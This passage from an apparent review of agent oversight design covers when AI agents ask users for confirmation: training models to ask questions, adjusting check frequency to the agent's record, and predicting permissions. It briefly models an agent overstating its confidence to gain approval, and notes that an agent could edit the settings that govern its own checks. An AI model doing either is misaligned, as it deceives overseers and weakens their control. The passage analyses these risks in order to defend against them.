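Suppose the agent books a 7 a.m. flight and the employee takes it without comment. She may be content, or she may have noticed the time too late to change it, or decided that complaining wasn't worth the effort. An agent that treats her silence as consent will record 7 a.m. as acceptable and book it again.

TellOnce can't make this mistake, because its rules must be based on something the user said. PAHF leaves its notes unchanged when the user says nothing. Both approaches are sensible, but if the employee quietly rebooks the flight herself, neither system detects the error, and PAHF's guarantee of one mistake per change no longer holds. The agent could make it easier for her to object by stating its assumption with the booking, for example "I assumed 7 a.m. was late enough for you."

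### What simulated users leave untested

The simulated users in these experiments are more helpful than most people. In PAHF, they report every mistake and usually supply the right answer. They also announce when their tastes change, as in "herbal tea used to be my favorite, but now I prefer coffee". Real users may drift from one habit to another without noticing, and they seldom change all their tastes at once, whereas PAHF's users do.

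Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared their simulated user with real ones. They took 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers, who had corrected an agent in 357 of them. On average, the simulator made a correction at 95% of the moments when the person had, and stayed silent at 94% of the others. But its corrections expressed the same underlying preference as the person's only 67% of the time, so it is a better guide to when such users object than to what they mean. AI researchers may also correct an agent more readily and more precisely than other people do.

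None of the experiments followed real people from one correction to their next tasks, so we don't know whether people would keep correcting an agent for months, or tolerate being asked "Was it the time, the day or the price?" after every refusal. They may also be unable to answer right away. The employee may have turned down the 6 a.m. flight on instinct, and may not know whether the time or the price put her off until she sees a cheaper 6 a.m. flight.

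## Experiments on learning when to ask and when to stop asking

Notes about a user's preferences aren't enough to determine how often an agent should interrupt her. Developers can train a model to decide this better, or the harness can adjust its checks as it collects information about the agent and the user. Training has worked fairly well with simulated users. Asking less often because the user has approved everything so far is riskier, since her approvals may be poor evidence of what she wants.

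### Training a model to ask

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned higher rewards. Trinh and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on HiL-Bench tasks. Ask-F1 gives only one score per task, so they also rewarded each question separately. A question about a planted gap earned 0.3 points, and an irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of the task, the agent also earned up to one point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found.

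An agent that found four of five gaps with 50 questions would score 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6, while one that never asked would score zero. If it found the same four with five questions, it would score 1.9. But an agent can still raise its expected reward by asking questions that will probably miss. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a gap. This reward may be good for training a model that asks too little, but many users would want better odds before being interrupted.

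The researchers trained the model separately on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing. In both domains, the trained model found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks, although it was not rewarded for solving them. Training in one domain also helped in the other, but less.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognising what it can't work out alone. It may also simply have learned to ask narrow questions, which would help in both domains because the simulated user rejects broad ones. Every task had missing information, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model would refrain from asking questions when a user's request was complete.

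### The price of a question

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, included some complete requests and penalized questions more heavily if they took the user more effort. They started with detailed coding and research requests and had a language model shorten them, from an average of 194 words to 11 for the coding tasks. Simulated users knew the full version. The agent lost 0.1 points for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as inspecting the code. The agent gained 0.05 if the full request contained the answers to all its questions. It also earned points for doing the task well and for following the user's stated preferences, such as being asked only multiple-choice questions.

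On a test of finding the code that needed changing, training raised the 36-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100. A version trained only to do the task well scored 56.8, so penalizing questions hardly affected performance. But 76% of sessions with the penalized model required little effort from the user, compared with 42% for the task-only version. The task-only version also followed users' preferences less often than the untrained model, 57% of the time compared with 69%.

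Through training, the model learned to distinguish vague coding requests from precise ones. It went from asking questions in half of the sessions with vague requests to asking in all of them, and it still seldom asked about precise requests.

In preliminary runs, Sun and colleagues varied the reward for questions:

| Reward for questions | Questions per task | Good questions per task | Share that were good |
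|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions, but also about 70% of the good ones. The small bonus brought some of the good ones back.

The penalty for each question in the reward corresponds to c in the basic rule for asking. If a successful task earns one point and a question loses 0.1, the model should learn to ask only when the answer would raise its chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.5, the answer would have to raise it by more than 50 points. But if every success earns one point, the model has no reason to be more careful when booking a non-refundable ticket than when writing a draft. To teach it to be more careful with the ticket, developers would have to subtract more points for booking the wrong one.

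Other methods change which behaviour they reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question according to how informative the answer is. This reward alone can't teach a model that never asks, because there is no answer to score, so the method adds a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests. *IntentRL* (2026) trains a smaller model to question the user before a long research task and penalises insignificant, repeated and off-topic questions. Matsnev did no training and relied on instructions and a fixed threshold, which did no better than chance on shopping requests.

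Sun and colleagues also tested their model with 33 people who had programming experience, across 300 coding sessions. It asked at least one question in 98% of its sessions, and people judged the number of questions about right in 79%. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved about as many problems as the untrained model (71% and 70%), so people probably preferred it to that model because of how it interacted. However, some complained of generic or excessive questions, and it asked more high-effort questions than the other models, although training had penalised those most. The simulated users had evidently misjudged how much work some questions would be for real people.

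### Adjusting checks to the agent's record

A harness that skips checks when the agent reports high confidence can reward exaggeration. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) models an agent that earns points both for reporting its confidence accurately and for the work it gets approval to do. Suppose its true chance of success is 70%, its chance of approval equals the confidence r it reports, and approval earns it 0.2 points. If it loses (r − 0.7)² points for misreporting, it maximizes its expected score by reporting 80%.

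The harness can estimate the agent's accuracy from results instead of relying on these reports. A standard method is the Beta–Bernoulli update. The harness starts with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which can be read as a record of *a* successes and *b* failures, and estimates accuracy as *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds one to *a*, and each failure adds one to *b*.

The table starts at Beta(9, 1), as if the agent had already succeeded nine times and failed once. The last column uses the square-root rule for spacing checks, with the times Zhou and colleagues assumed for image editing.

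| What has happened | Distribution | Estimated accuracy | Steps between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Beta(9, 1) | 0.900 | 4 |
| 20 successes | Beta(29, 1) | 0.967 | 7 |
| Then one failure | Beta(29, 2) | 0.935 | 5 |
| Then 20 more successes | Beta(49, 2) | 0.961 | 6 |

The checks become less frequent while the agent does well and more frequent after a failure. It would then take 29 successes in a row to bring the estimate back to its previous level.

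Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment said they wanted something similar. One compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work they would check until the employee had done the task correctly several times. People revise their estimates of an AI's accuracy with experience, but *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that these estimates are imperfect and often lag behind the AI's actual performance.

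The estimate also changes slowly when the record is long. After 1,000 successes, one failure barely changes it, even if the developer has just replaced the model or the user has given the model a new kind of task. To make the estimate respond faster, the harness can give old results less weight. If each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, a long record counts as only about 20 steps, and a failure after a long run of successes lowers the estimate to about 95%.

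A more serious problem is that the harness counts only the failures somebody notices. Suppose the agent gets 10% of its steps wrong and the user catches 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. The harness would record a failure rate of about 1.4% and place checks about 11 steps apart instead of four, so users who miss more errors would get fewer checks.

### Predicting what a user would allow

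The harness can also try to learn how the user would answer if asked. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts whether someone would share a piece of data with an assistant. The system gave a language model the person's earlier answers, background such as their age and attitude to privacy, and recommendations based on people who had answered similarly.

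| Earlier requests available to the model | Accuracy | Share of refusals wrongly predicted as grants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A few answers helped a lot. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether such a system is safe. People granted permission in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions used for training and testing, so a system that always predicted "yes" would have been 69% accurate while getting every refusal wrong.

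With the full history, 7.2% of the requests the system would have granted were ones the person had refused. Letting it grant all those requests without asking is worthwhile only if a wrong grant is, on average, less than about 14 times as bad as an extra question. That may be true when the grant reveals someone's taste in films, but probably not when it reveals a passport number, since the user can't undo the disclosure. Wrong refusals are usually easier to fix, because the agent can still ask.

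Letting the system act only when it was confident raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but it then decided just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Average accuracy ranged from 97.6% for the fifth of users it predicted best to 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst, whose choices tended to vary more from one area of life to another.

The test also left out the most difficult answers, as Wu and colleagues included only "always share" and "never share". For data that the task needed, participants chose one of the "ask me next time" options more than half the time. A system that predicted "yes" for these requests might guess the person's current answer correctly but ignore their wish to decide again next time.

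An assistant that perfectly predicts users' choices can still reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. An assistant trained on those choices would learn to share data that the task didn't need.

### Why past approvals are weak evidence

An approval is good evidence of what a user wants only if she would have refused an action she didn't want. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she wants an action. If she always approves actions she wants but refuses only 13.6% of those she doesn't, her approval raises that chance to 54%. Twenty such approvals would raise it to 95% if they were independent, but if she approves everything out of habit, the later ones add almost no evidence.

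*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) likewise points out that when people review an AI's research, a record of their accept and reject decisions doesn't show whether they approved the work carefully or rubber-stamped it. A user who turns prompts off also hasn't necessarily come to trust the agent. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging files involved automatic approval, and it argues that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* said there was no way to go through all the requests.

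The design of the permission system may also affect what people approve. In Yan's experiment, 35% of people who decided on each action individually let the assistant read their private messages. Among people who had set rules in advance, 54% did, even when the total included everyone whose rule prohibited it. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with rules, people had approved 133. An agent that learned from those approvals would have concluded that its users wanted a much wider scope than they had given it.

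Even if the user checks everything carefully and finds no mistakes in 100 runs, the failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 clean runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the record rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. The non-refundable ticket in the earlier example required 99.8% confidence, which would take about 1,500 clean bookings to establish, or 150 years for an employee who makes ten trips a year.

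She can't shorten the wait by counting other work, because success at small tasks is weak evidence about rare, irreversible ones. An agent may have edited hundreds of files correctly but never bought a ticket. The harness can keep a separate record for each kind of action, but the record for purchases will grow very slowly. If it combines the records, it repeats the mistake of the agents that applied a remark about small coding chores to a $1.2 million payment run.

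### Adapting where mistakes can be undone

Agents can still learn from approvals despite these problems. If an agent wrongly stops asking before it edits a draft, the user can restore the old version and the agent can start asking again. The harness can therefore experiment freely with how often the agent asks before making changes that are easy to undo. The agent should keep asking before purchases, messages and permanent deletions unless the user has explicitly allowed it to act within a limit, such as a travel budget.

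*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which runs coding agents for scientific work, has fixed checks of this kind. By default, an agent can read anything it needs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but it needs confirmation to submit a workflow or write elsewhere in the user's home directory. Some files outside the project control the agent's permissions, so an unapproved edit to them could remove the other checks. An adaptive harness needs the same protection, because otherwise an agent might change the settings that determine when it must ask. The checks are fixed only while the user keeps the default mode, because users can switch to a mode without confirmations.

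The harness can also randomly select completed work for closer review, including work the user has already approved. These reviews would give the Beta–Bernoulli update better evidence than routine approvals do and show how many of the user's approvals were mistaken. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 reversible actions in a month and someone carefully reviews 100 of them. If 2% of the actions are wrong, the sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 10%. Sampling can therefore reveal that an agent has become unreliable at routine work, but it is unlikely to catch a rare mistake, such as one that empties an account.

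Researchers have tested only parts of this approach. The training experiments, mostly with simulated users, show that models can learn to ask better questions. Wu and colleagues tested their predictions on survey answers, not on an agent in use. *PegasusAI Studio* shows that fixed checks are practical but doesn't compare them with an alternative. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes adjusting an agent's autonomy to its measured reliability as promising but doesn't test it. Zhou and colleagues kept each agent's accuracy fixed and left mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to later work. They also chose not to adapt to individual users, because that would have required data from long-term use.
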